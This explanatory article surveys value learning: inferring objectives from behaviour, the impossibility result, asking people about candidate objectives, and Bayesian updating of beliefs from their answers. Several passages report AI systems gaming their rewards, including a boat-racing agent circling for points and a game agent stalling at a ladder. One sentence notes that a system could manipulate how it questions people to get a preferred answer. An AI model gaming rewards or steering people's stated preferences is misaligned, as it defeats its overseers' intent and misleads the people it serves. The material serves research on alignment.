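# Asking humans about candidate objectives in value learning

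## What value learning is and why a system would ask

Value learning is an approach to building AI systems that infer what people want from evidence, instead of working towards a goal their designers fixed in advance. The evidence can be what people do, what they say, or which of two results they pick. An objective is whatever the system tries to achieve. It can be expressed in words ("keep the house tidy") or as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or course of events, with higher numbers for better ones.

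Researchers turned to inference because writing such a rule by hand easily goes wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Somebody must express the job as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple rule that roughly captures it will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a real case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a learning program never finished the course because a bug let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles.

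How much the system has to learn depends on the use. A program that only imitates people can at best match them. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger aim of learning an objective that captures what humans care about so well that a more capable system could pursue it better than they can. Such a system would act in situations where no human has demonstrated what to do, so it matters a great deal whether it learned the right objective or only one that fitted the examples. It is also unclear what "human values" are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the term notoriously imprecise and observes that most theory and practice uses preferences instead.

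### A household assistant and its candidates

Suppose a household assistant, a program that helps someone run their daily life, can see that person's step count, weight, hours of sleep and blood pressure. Its job is to help the person achieve whatever they want from looking after themselves. It does not know what that is, but treats three objectives as possible: a long life, feeling well from day to day, and good readings at check-ups. These are its candidate objectives, the possible objectives it may ask the person about. A query is a question it asks the person to learn their objective, such as "Which of these matters most to you?"

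The assistant can observe the person before asking anything. Over several months, the person walks every evening and goes to bed earlier, and their weight and blood pressure gradually fall. They may be doing this because they want to live to ninety, because they have noticed that they feel better after a walk and a full night's sleep, or because they dread their doctor's disapproval at a checkup in March. All three candidate objectives fit the record, and another year of the same evening walks would not help the assistant distinguish between them.

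This starts to matter only when the assistant has to consider new options, rather than just suggest more walks. For example, a tablet might improve the readings but cause tiredness and add nothing to life expectancy, while a strict diet might add some years but leave the person hungry and irritable without changing the readings.

| If the objective is | Evening walk | Tablet | Strict diet |
|---|---|---|---|
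| Long life | recommend | no reason to | recommend |
| Feeling well day to day | recommend | advise against | advise against |
| Good readings at check-ups | recommend | recommend | no reason to |

The assistant has only ever seen the first column.

### Many reward functions for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals, expressed as a reward function, from its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for the behaviour that maximises a given reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. The set is large, a problem they call degeneracy. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, points out that the set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every behaviour is optimal under it.

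Ng and Russell choose a reward function from that set that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives, which a computer can do efficiently. They present this tie-breaking rule as a heuristic. Applied to the assistant, it would favour an objective on which the evening walk scores far higher than the sofa, but the rule provides no evidence about why this person walks.

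Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding five to each doesn't change how the outcomes rank. An observer can remove more of it by watching the same person choose in enough different circumstances, such as when offered the tablet and when offered the diet. But this assumes that the person always picks what is best by their own standards, and people don't always do that.

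### Opposite goals behind the same act

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore model a person as two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The planner is everything that turns the reward function into behavior, including skill, foresight, forgetfulness and bias. An observer sees only the behavior the two produce together.

Take a single evening with two options, the walk and the sofa. In one account of the person, the walk is worth 1, the sofa 0, and the planner picks the option with the highest value, so the person walks. In the opposite account the walk is worth −1, the sofa 0, and the planner picks the option with the *lowest* value. This person hates walking, is perfectly incompetent at getting what they want, and walks. In general, for any planner $p$ define an opposite planner $-p$ by

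$$(-p)(R) = p(-R).$$

Feed the opposite planner the opposite reward function and the two minus signs cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

They cancel in every situation, so further observation cannot distinguish the two accounts. Other accounts also fit the same behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. This is true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every circumstance, so more behavioural data would not help.

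An agent that doesn't know the reward function can incur high regret, which is the gap between the reward from the best course of action and the reward from the one it chose. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever such an agent does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

Preferring simpler hypotheses does not let a learner rule out that a person reliably does the thing they least want, however contrived that seems. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this by measuring the simplicity of an account as the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Turning an account into its opposite adds only two minus signs to the program, so the two come out about equally simple. Some absurd accounts are among the shortest, such as one on which the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they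 did. A realistic account has to be longer because it must specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine.

The argument about signs holds for any reasonable programming language. The restriction to reasonable languages matters because one can always design a language in which the true account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that realistic accounts are far from the simplest, but they label this a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. A peer reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS complained that the paper makes claims about human behaviour without any experiment on humans. That is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but the argument about signs does not depend on such experiments.

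### What people assume about each other

Yet people infer one another's wishes fairly well. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong gives the example of Alice, who calls while playing poker with Bob. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to lose to him. Armstrong agrees that further observation, such as seeing how she responds when Bob flirts or hearing what she tells her closest friends, would distinguish these two Alices. But it could not exclude a third Alice, who wants Bob yet behaves in every situation, even when confiding in friends, exactly as the Alice who wants money would. Observers rule her out because she doesn't fit their idea of a human being, which they could not have learned from her behaviour.

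Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational "normative assumptions". Observation alone cannot supply them. Because people largely share these assumptions, Armstrong describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". One commenter on his essay replied that extracting the assumptions from people is no easier than extracting their preferences. Armstrong agreed but denied that the task is insoluble.

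*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how much the assumption matters. It starts with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, whose behavior is easy to predict but whose preferences are easy to misread. The paper's program allows for people's tendency to overweight immediate rewards, which leads the same person to take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow but prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. In one experiment, the program was shown a simulated diner who ended up at a donut shop two times out of three and at a vegetarian café the other time. A program that doesn't allow for this tendency concludes that the diner prefers donuts. The paper's program gave a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the café and giving in to temptation on the way.

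The same observations led to opposite conclusions. A figure of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, and it depends on how much random human error the program allows for. Still, when Evans and colleagues showed 120 people similar paths, after earlier episodes that suggested a taste for the café, the explanations participants rated highest also involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

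Temptation is only one of many reasons people's behaviour can depart from their preferences. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, hold that the true relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model the field uses to relate them. Predicting behaviour accurately doesn't solve this problem because, as Steinhardt and Evans argue, machine learning is good at predicting the signals it observes but less good at inferring the unobserved quantities behind them. The assistant might predict tomorrow's step count to within fifty steps without identifying why the person walks. If the person stays up until 2 a.m., it cannot determine whether they care little about sleep or care a lot and are bad at going to bed.

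### What a question adds

The person, however, may know what they want. No one could tell from a blood pressure reading that a person wants to be around for their grandchildren, but that goal bears directly on the tablet and the diet, neither of which has come up before.

However, asking humans does not avoid the impossibility result. An answer is another piece of behaviour, and it is as consistent with the person always naming the objective they care about least as it is with them being honest. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers simply asking humans, but objects that they lie, mislead and contradict themselves. Training the system to discount lies does not help much, because someone has to label the lies, which means asking humans again.

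Asking people replaces a very broad assumption with a narrower one. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, for example, a commenter proposed that a system should first learn how people want their lives to go, and only then work out the rest of their values. The essay's author replied that this amounts to assuming that everything people do may be a mistake except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this assumption was better than most, but possibly false. The commenter answered that he himself was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go.

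Even so, asking looks like the better option for the household assistant. If it learns only from the person's behavior, it has to explain every late night and skipped walk. For an answer to be useful, the person must know roughly whether they would rather feel rested or live longer, and have no strong reason to hide it. The assistant can then calculate how far a single answer should shift the probabilities of the three candidate objectives.

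### Asking about objectives and comparing outputs

Developers of language models already put an enormous number of questions to people, but mostly of another sort. A person sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. The best-known demonstration of the method is the work of Christiano and colleagues, who used it on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, taking three to five seconds per pair. The program fitted a reward function $\hat r$ to the choices, on the assumption that the chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

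$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat r_1}}{e^{\hat r_1} + e^{\hat r_2}},$$

where $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the total rewards over each clip. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. (They also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the contractor answered at random.) Between half an hour and five hours of a contractor's time sufficed for most of the tasks, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody knew how to write a reward function.

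Comparisons work well when people can judge a result but can't define what makes it good. People can recognise a decent backflip without being able to perform or define one, and they can often choose the better of two letters without being able to explain what is wrong with the other. But the contractors who compared the clips had first read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. That description already stated the objective, and the comparisons showed how well each clip met it.

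The household assistant has no such description. It could show the person two plans for next week, one with longer walks and one with earlier nights, and learn that they prefer the walks, but it still wouldn't know which of the three candidate objectives explained the choice. A comparison separates the candidates only if the two plans trade one off against another, as a week on the tablet and a week without it would. To construct such a pair, the system must already have identified the candidates. Comparisons can reveal trade-offs better than a direct question can, such as how much tiredness the person will accept for a given reduction in blood pressure. A query about the objective can reveal the reason behind a whole class of choices, including ones nobody has thought to show. But it relies on the person's knowledge of themselves, and on the person and the system understanding the words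 in the same way.

That reliance causes trouble even when the person is honest and willing. The list may leave out what they care about. Perhaps they walk in the evening because a neighbour does, but if asked to pick from three wrong candidates, they will still give an answer. Asking may also change the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which people's assessments of their own values shifted when only the order of the questions changed, and a system that benefits from a particular answer could do much more than reorder questions to get it. Or the person may look at the three options and sincerely say that they just want to be healthy, which leaves the assistant with no rule for relating the word "healthy" to its four measurements.

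## Where the candidate objectives come from

Whoever made up the household assistant example supplied its three candidate objectives. A working system needs a method for producing candidates, and it won't ask people about any objective that the method misses. Candidates can come from a designer, from people who teach the system what to pay attention to, or from past behaviour. More recently, researchers have used language models to propose principles that would explain recorded choices.

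### Weighted sums of features

A common starting point is a list of measurable features that a designer picks. An objective is then a set of weights on those features:

$$R(a) = w_1 f_1(a) + w_2 f_2(a) + \dots + w_n f_n(a).$$

For the assistant, $f_1(a)$ might be the years of life that plan $a$ should add, $f_2(a)$ the tiredness it causes and $f_3(a)$ the drop in blood pressure. The objective "long life" puts all the weight on $f_1$. Every other set of weights is also a candidate, so even a few features give infinitely many objectives. A method such as Active Inverse Reward Design can present some of them to the designer in a question.

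The sum assumes that each feature has a value of its own. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) relies on this assumption and gives a case where it fails: someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. The sum also fails for a person who enjoys an evening walk after a good night's sleep and hates it after a bad one, unless the designer has added a feature for the combination.

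Designers also tend to give weight to things that people want only as a means to something else. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses an example with three places to show how much damage even a small weight of this kind can do. An agent earns nothing at the first place, loses 1 per step at the second and collects a large prize at the third, which it can reach only through the second. After each prize, it returns to the first place and takes a long time to leave.

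Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a full round takes a hundred steps. Going round then earns $(100-1)/100$, just under 1 per step. The designer knows that the second place leads to the prize, so suppose the designer gives it 5 points. Under this rule, going round earns 1.05 per step and standing still in the second place earns 5. An agent that maximises the rule stays there for good and really loses 1 per step, the worst result available. The effect depends on the prize being large and rare. A designer who gives a little weight to weekly blood pressure readings takes the same risk, because a long life is also a large and distant reward.

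### Features that people teach

The people whose preferences are being learned can supply features themselves. Peng and colleagues ask a person which of two mushrooms they prefer, and then which features mattered. They treat any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, which lets them generate more data. If someone prefers mushroom (0, 1) to mushroom (10, 2) and says that only the first number mattered, perhaps because it measures poison, they should also prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1). In experiments on mushroom picking and flight booking, using both choices and reasons worked better than using either alone. In a user study, the extra questions did not significantly increase people's effort. The method's weak point is its assumption that unmentioned features are irrelevant, since people may name only the first reasons that come to mind.

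Some features are easier to show than to name. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and Tomlin (2020) have a person guide a robot arm by hand from positions where a feature is strong to positions where it is weak, for instance from right beside a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns a function that changes steadily along that path and adds it to its list of features. A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), has people teach the features one at a time before they teach the combined reward.

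Bobu and Tomlin compared their method with one that learns a reward directly from demonstrations of the whole task, using a physical arm and a user study in simulation. Their method needed less data and generalised better. But the robot can build new features only from what its sensors record. It can work out the distance to a laptop from that data. The assistant has only its four measurements, and it may not be able to work out how the person feels on a Tuesday from those.

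### Objectives inferred from what people did

Past behaviour is consistent with many objectives, and a learned reward can treat a means as an end, just as a handwritten one can. Van Roy gives the example of a program that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from people's comparisons of short clips. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People prefer a clip in which the character gets nearer to the key, but the fitting procedure attributes that preference to events within the clip, so being at the top of the ladder becomes rewarding in itself. The trained program climbed the ladder and stalled at the top. Van Roy and a colleague have proposed a choice model that also accounts for the character's prospects when the clip ends.

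A plan can be more informative than a choice because it shows what outcome the person expected. In *Goal Alignment* (2024), Mechergui and Sreedharan describe someone who asks a household robot for tea and tells it to fetch the ladder, climb up and take the good tea leaves from the top of the cupboard. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can run the plan through a model of what the person believes about robots and list everything that would be true at the end. The list would include that the tea is made, the leaves are good and the ladder stands by the cupboard. The person's real goal must be on the list, though most of the items are side effects.

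The robot then asks about individual items. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking "are you sure you only need tea?" would fail because people don't remember to specify that tea should contain water, but that they can answer "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" They tested the method on 25 standard planning problems with simulated users. In 13 of them, the robot didn't need to ask anything because it could bring about everything the person expected. In the block-stacking problems, it asked about nearly every item, even though the lists had only three to eight items. The method assumes that the robot knows what the person believes about it, which is a strong assumption outside a simulation.

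### Objectives written by a language model

These methods work with features that somebody has named or demonstrated, or with facts that a planner already represents. A language model can instead propose candidates in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of texts in which a person has marked the one they prefer, and tries to recover a short list of principles, a "constitution", that would let a language model reproduce those choices. A model suggests reasons for each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar suggestions and keeps one at random from each group. A model then applies each principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often the result agrees or disagrees with the person's choice and keeps the principles with the best balance.

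The hardest test used replies that people had already compared for AlpacaEval, a benchmark for language models. Findeis and colleagues reversed every preference, so that the method had to find principles contrary to the model's usual judgements. They extracted constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66 per cent of the time with a constitution and 27 per cent without one. With 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, the figures were 61 and 34 per cent. A constitution did not improve agreement with the original labels, since the model mostly agreed with them already. Removing the steps that test and filter the principles hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method, so a language model's first guesses about why people choose one reply over another are of little use until they are tested.

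Findeis and colleagues state that a principle can match the choices without having caused them, and that several constitutions may fit the choices equally well. Their method also produced a principle favouring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". This principle matched about 57 per cent of the choices to which it applied in two large datasets, though probably no one would accept it as an objective.

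*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) brings in the language model later. The method first converts each reply in a pair into a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder redescribes that difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model then looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. A regression estimates how much the feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

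Across seven datasets, these features scored 0.672 at predicting choices, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An uninterpretable reward model scored 0.766. In one dataset, some annotators had written down their reasons, and 60.4 per cent of those reasons matched at least one active feature, against 33.3 per cent for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This is decent evidence that the descriptions capture something people had in mind, although the match rate for inactive features shows that a short description can fit a reason quite loosely.

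One result from a dataset called Community Alignment would make a bad candidate objective. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that they disliked hearing about sustainability when they had asked about something else. The candidate "This person is against sustainability" fits their recorded choices well, but asking the person a single question would probably rule it out.

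*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) builds questions about candidate objectives into its method. A language model writes reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses them into a few named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films or "privacy" for moral dilemmas. The method then locates each dimension in the numerical encoding of the options. Participants made 20 choices. Some saw three proposed inferences about their preferences under each choice and could affirm or remove them, while others could regrade them on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

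Even without this feedback, a model restricted to ten of the named dimensions predicted unseen choices more accurately than one restricted to ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. The named dimensions covered only about 15 per cent of the variation between options, but they predicted people's choices at least as well as the ten statistically best dimensions, which have no names.

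### When the right candidate is missing

All of these methods can miss what the person cares about. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. If both replies in every pair take a secular view, no analysis of the dataset can show whether people would prefer a traditional one. The assistant's record of evening walks has the same limitation.

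A system that works from a fixed list of objectives doesn't detect when the true one is missing. Suppose the person walks because a neighbour does, which isn't on the assistant's list, and stays in for five evenings when the neighbour goes away. The assistant assigns a 2 per cent chance of skipping any given evening to someone who wants a long life, 1 per cent to someone who wants to feel well, and 0.1 per cent to someone who dreads the check-up. After each evening it multiplies the probability of each candidate by the corresponding figure, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which preserves only their ratios. Starting from equal probabilities, five skipped evenings make a long life $2^5 = 32$ times as probable as feeling well. The assistant now gives a long life a probability of 97 per cent, even though someone who wanted one would skip five evenings in a row only about three times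 in a billion.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have a robot keep track of how badly everything fits. They assume that a person with objective $\theta$ gives input $u$ with probability

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)},$$

where $C_\theta(u)$ is the cost of that input by the person's own standards. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfection. Other methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with $\theta$, and if it comes out low for every $\theta$ on the list, the list probably lacks the right one.

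They recruited 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three features in every case, but the researchers sometimes told people to attend to a feature it lacked. They predicted that the robot would find the right weights with a high $\beta$ when it had the feature people were attending to, and would leave the probabilities evenly spread with a low $\beta$ when it didn't. Their results supported both predictions.

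Corrections to a moving robot call for a quicker estimate. The robot compares the person's push $u$ with the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ sets the cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down, the two pushes nearly agree and $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone who wants the cup upright twists the arm, which is a wasteful way of changing its height. A robot with a fixed $\beta$ and only one feature, distance to the table, took the twisting for a wish about height and began to oscillate. With the estimated $\beta$ it largely ignored the correction. That prevented the wrong lesson, but the robot still knew nothing about keeping cups upright.

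The quicker method also gives the robot a formal version of "none of these", a variable for whether the known features explain the input at all. The assistant could use a similar variable. If "none of these" starts at 1 per cent and gives each skipped evening a one-in-ten chance, its probability rises to about 99 per cent after the same five evenings. But the one in ten is a guess, and with a higher figure, "none of these" would become the explanation for every odd observation. Bobu and colleagues set their figure using practice sessions in which they had told people what to aim for, and so knew whether the robot had the right feature.

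A low $\beta$ may also mean that the person is clumsy or distracted. With a longer list of candidates, some entry will explain almost any single input fairly well, so the system needs a lot of varied input to detect that no entry explains all of it. It then has to ask for something new. When its features can't explain a correction, Bobu and Tomlin's robot asks for a demonstration of the missing feature. The assistant could include "none of these" among the answers to its query and follow it with an open question, perhaps in an interview run by a language model. Tired people will sometimes choose "none of these" just to finish, but that is a smaller problem for the assistant than confidently believing in the wrong objective.

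### Candidates that merely sound good

Asking people an open question, or prompting a language model to try harder, can produce any number of further candidates. The system might then keep the one people approve of most, but approval depends partly on whether a candidate describes what the person wants and partly on how well it reads. For example, many people who dread the doctor and mainly want "good readings at check-ups" will still choose "living fully and with vitality" because it sounds better.

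Searching through more candidates makes this overestimate larger. Suppose a candidate's approval is the sum of its truth and the appeal of its wording, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The best of ten candidates then scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average on approval, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. On average, half of that lead comes from wording, though the winner still gets truer as the search widens. If a few phrasings are extraordinarily appealing, so that wording has a longer tail than truth, almost all of the winner's lead in a very wide search comes from its wording.

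Wojtowicz and colleagues have evidence that people's approval of a summary of their preferences does not always match its accuracy. They showed each participant two such summaries, one that used the participant's feedback and one based only on the participant's choices, and asked which they preferred.

| Feedback | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the summary using feedback |
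|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The last column is based on ratings on a six-point scale, and a positive figure means that participants preferred the summary that used their feedback. In the third row they clearly did, although that summary predicted their choices no better. Approval and accuracy rose together in the other three rows, so this is one failure in four. Even this may not be a failure, because people might know something about their taste in films that 20 choices don't reveal, and they had helped to write the summary they liked.

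An obvious safeguard is to show people what a candidate objective would lead to. Van Roy imagines the genie asking King Midas, who has wished for everything he touches to turn to gold, "are you really sure? even food?" The assistant could explain that "good readings at check-ups" means taking a tablet that causes tiredness and does not increase life expectancy. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a small version of this by asking participants to rate one predicted choice from each model. In the film condition where feedback had not improved accuracy, people still rated the feedback model's prediction higher. One example per model is very little to go on, and a person would need to see several consequences, including some unwelcome ones.

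Testing candidate objectives on choices the system hasn't yet used guards against accepting one just because it is well worded, but it would let through a principle that favours overly long replies. People would reject that principle as soon as they read it, so it makes sense to require both human approval and a reasonable fit to the choices.

The designer can also limit how hard the system searches for objectives that people will approve of. Wojtowicz and colleagues fixed their ten dimensions before any participant saw them, so the procedure could not adjust the wording until people liked it. A system could also pick at random among the candidates that pass a modest approval threshold, instead of taking the most popular one. Limiting the search makes the system more likely to miss the right objective, so it becomes even more important to include "none of these" as an option.

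## How an answer changes what the system believes

Once the household assistant has a list of candidate objectives, it can ask a question and use the answer to revise their probabilities. One answer rarely shows for certain which objective is right, because people misread questions, change their minds or pick at random. For example, someone who wants to feel well will sometimes choose the plan that suits a long life. How much the assistant should revise the probabilities depends on how often this happens, so it needs a response model, which is an assumption about how likely each answer is given what the person wants.

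Most researchers use the same one. If $v_\theta(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to someone whose objective is $\theta$, then the probability that this person chooses $a$ is

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta v_\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta v_\theta(b)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. In other words, the probability is proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{value})$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the answers are, as it did for Bobu and colleagues' robot, from random choice at zero to near-perfect choice at high values. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the formula that Christiano and colleagues fitted to comparisons of video clips, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference in value between the options matters, and people make more mistakes when it is small.

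### One answer, worked through

Suppose the assistant's priors (its probabilities before the answer) for the candidate objectives are 0.5 for a long life, 0.3 for feeling well and 0.2 for good readings. It then offers the person two plans, A and B, and assumes $\beta = 2$.

| Objective | Prior | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of answering "A" | Probability after "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long life | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
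| Feeling well | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Good readings | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The fifth column comes from the response model. For example, someone who wants a long life answers "A" with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1) = 0.88$. The last column is the share of people answering "A" who have each objective. In a group of a thousand people whose objectives follow the priors, about 440 of the 500 who want a long life answer "A", along with 36 of the 300 who want to feel well and 100 of the 200 who want good readings. Of these 576 people, 440, or 76 per cent, want a long life.

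This is Bayes' rule, the same multiplying and rescaling that the assistant applied to the skipped evenings:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\text{answer} \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

The results are the posterior. The probability that the objective is good readings falls slightly, from 0.20 to 0.17, because someone with that objective has no preference between the plans and would answer "A" half the time, whereas the assistant expected "A" 58 per cent of the time overall. If the person had answered "B", the posterior would have been 0.14, 0.62 and 0.24.

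### Overrating the person's reliability

The next table shows what the assistant would believe with other values of $\beta$ it could have used, first after the answer "A" and then if it asks again a week later and the person answers "B". Each cell gives the probabilities of a long life, feeling well and good readings, in that order.

| Assumed $\beta$ | After "A" | After "A", then "B" |
|---|---|---|
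| 0.5 | 0.59, 0.22, 0.19 | 0.49, 0.30, 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.76, 0.06, 0.17 | 0.39, 0.24, 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.83, 0.00002, 0.17 | 0.0005, 0.0003, 0.999 |

If the person's true $\beta$ is 2, someone who wants to feel well answers "A" about one time in eight. An assistant that assumes $\beta = 10$ puts that chance at one in 22,000, so a single "A" almost rules out feeling well as the objective. The second answer makes the error worse, because at $\beta = 10$ practically nobody who prefers one plan to the other would give both answers. The assistant becomes 99.9 per cent sure that the person wants good readings, although neither answer favoured that objective.

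Setting $\beta$ too low does less damage than setting it too high. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under their true objective shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. If the person never errs, their true objective still fits best, or ties for best, at any $\beta$. They advise erring on the low side. A low $\beta$ requires more questions, however, since at $\beta = 0.5$ the answer "A" barely changes the assistant's beliefs.

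It would be better to measure $\beta$, but a person's ordinary answers don't reveal it. If someone picks A 88 per cent of the time, perhaps A is worth 1 more to them and their $\beta$ is 2, or A is worth 2 more and their $\beta$ is 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration reward, an objective the researcher already knows. Ghosal and colleagues gave people four such objectives, asked for feedback five times on each and fitted $\beta$ to the results. In simulations with very noisy feedback, the fitted value led to much better inferences than the default of 1. The assistant could ask the person to choose plans for an imaginary friend who cares only about living long. People may well be more consistent about the friend's single aim than about their own aims, so the measured $\beta$ would probably be too high.

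### Strength of preference

The learner can also learn from people's mistakes. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, consider two options, one slightly better than the other. A perfectly reliable person always picks the better one, so the learner never finds out how small the difference is. Someone who confuses options of similar value will sometimes pick the worse one, and a learner that knows that person's $\beta$ can infer the size of the difference from how often this happens.

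Reliable answers to easy questions are poor evidence of how much something matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares two pairs of replies. The replies in one pair differ only by an obvious spelling error, while in the other, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better reply in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. The paper also finds that the model poorly predicts how strongly people say they prefer a reply when asked directly.

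The time people take to answer may help the system estimate how much more they value one option than another. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option or the other accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. Decisions are faster when the difference in value is larger. The model gives the same choice probabilities as the usual formula, but also uses response time as evidence of the difference in value. The assistant would have to allow for people who answer slowly for reasons unrelated to the choice.

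### A stated objective as evidence

People also state objectives outright, and a system can treat such a statement like any other answer. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) do this for reward functions written by a designer. They assume that the designer chose the function because it leads to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, but they make no such assumption about other situations.

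Their example is a robot that has to reach a target over dirt paths and grass. The designer rewards it for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't anticipate lava, so her reward function has no meaningful penalty for it. A robot that optimizes the function literally may drive through lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the probability of the designer's choice as

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right).$$

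Here $\tilde w$ is the weights she wrote down, and $w^*$ is the weights that express what she really wants. $\tilde M$ is the environment she had in mind, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of the route $\xi$ that the robot would take there if it followed $\tilde w$. This is the usual response model, in which the options are all the reward functions she could have written, and the value of each is how well the resulting behaviour would serve her true aim in that environment.

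There is no lava in $\tilde M$, so every route has a lava count of zero, and the true weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. A designer who dreads lava and one who doesn't mind it are therefore equally likely to write the same reward function, so seeing that function should not change the robot's uncertainty about lava.

Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. If it maximises its average reward over all the weights it considers possible, it acts as if it were certain of the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had it draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. They trained it on simulated maps that were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, then tested it on maps that contained 5 per cent lava. The robot that treated the reward function as evidence ran into lava less often than the one that took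 it literally, even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw sensor readings. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three known types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The other had a harder inference to make, because it had to work out from the sorted terrain both which weights matched the designer's intended behaviour and how unsure to be about them.

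The designers in these tests were simulated too, and the method assumes that their errors are random. The method also makes the robot so cautious that, according to the paper, it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as firmly as it avoids lava.

### Two readings of "I want to be healthy"

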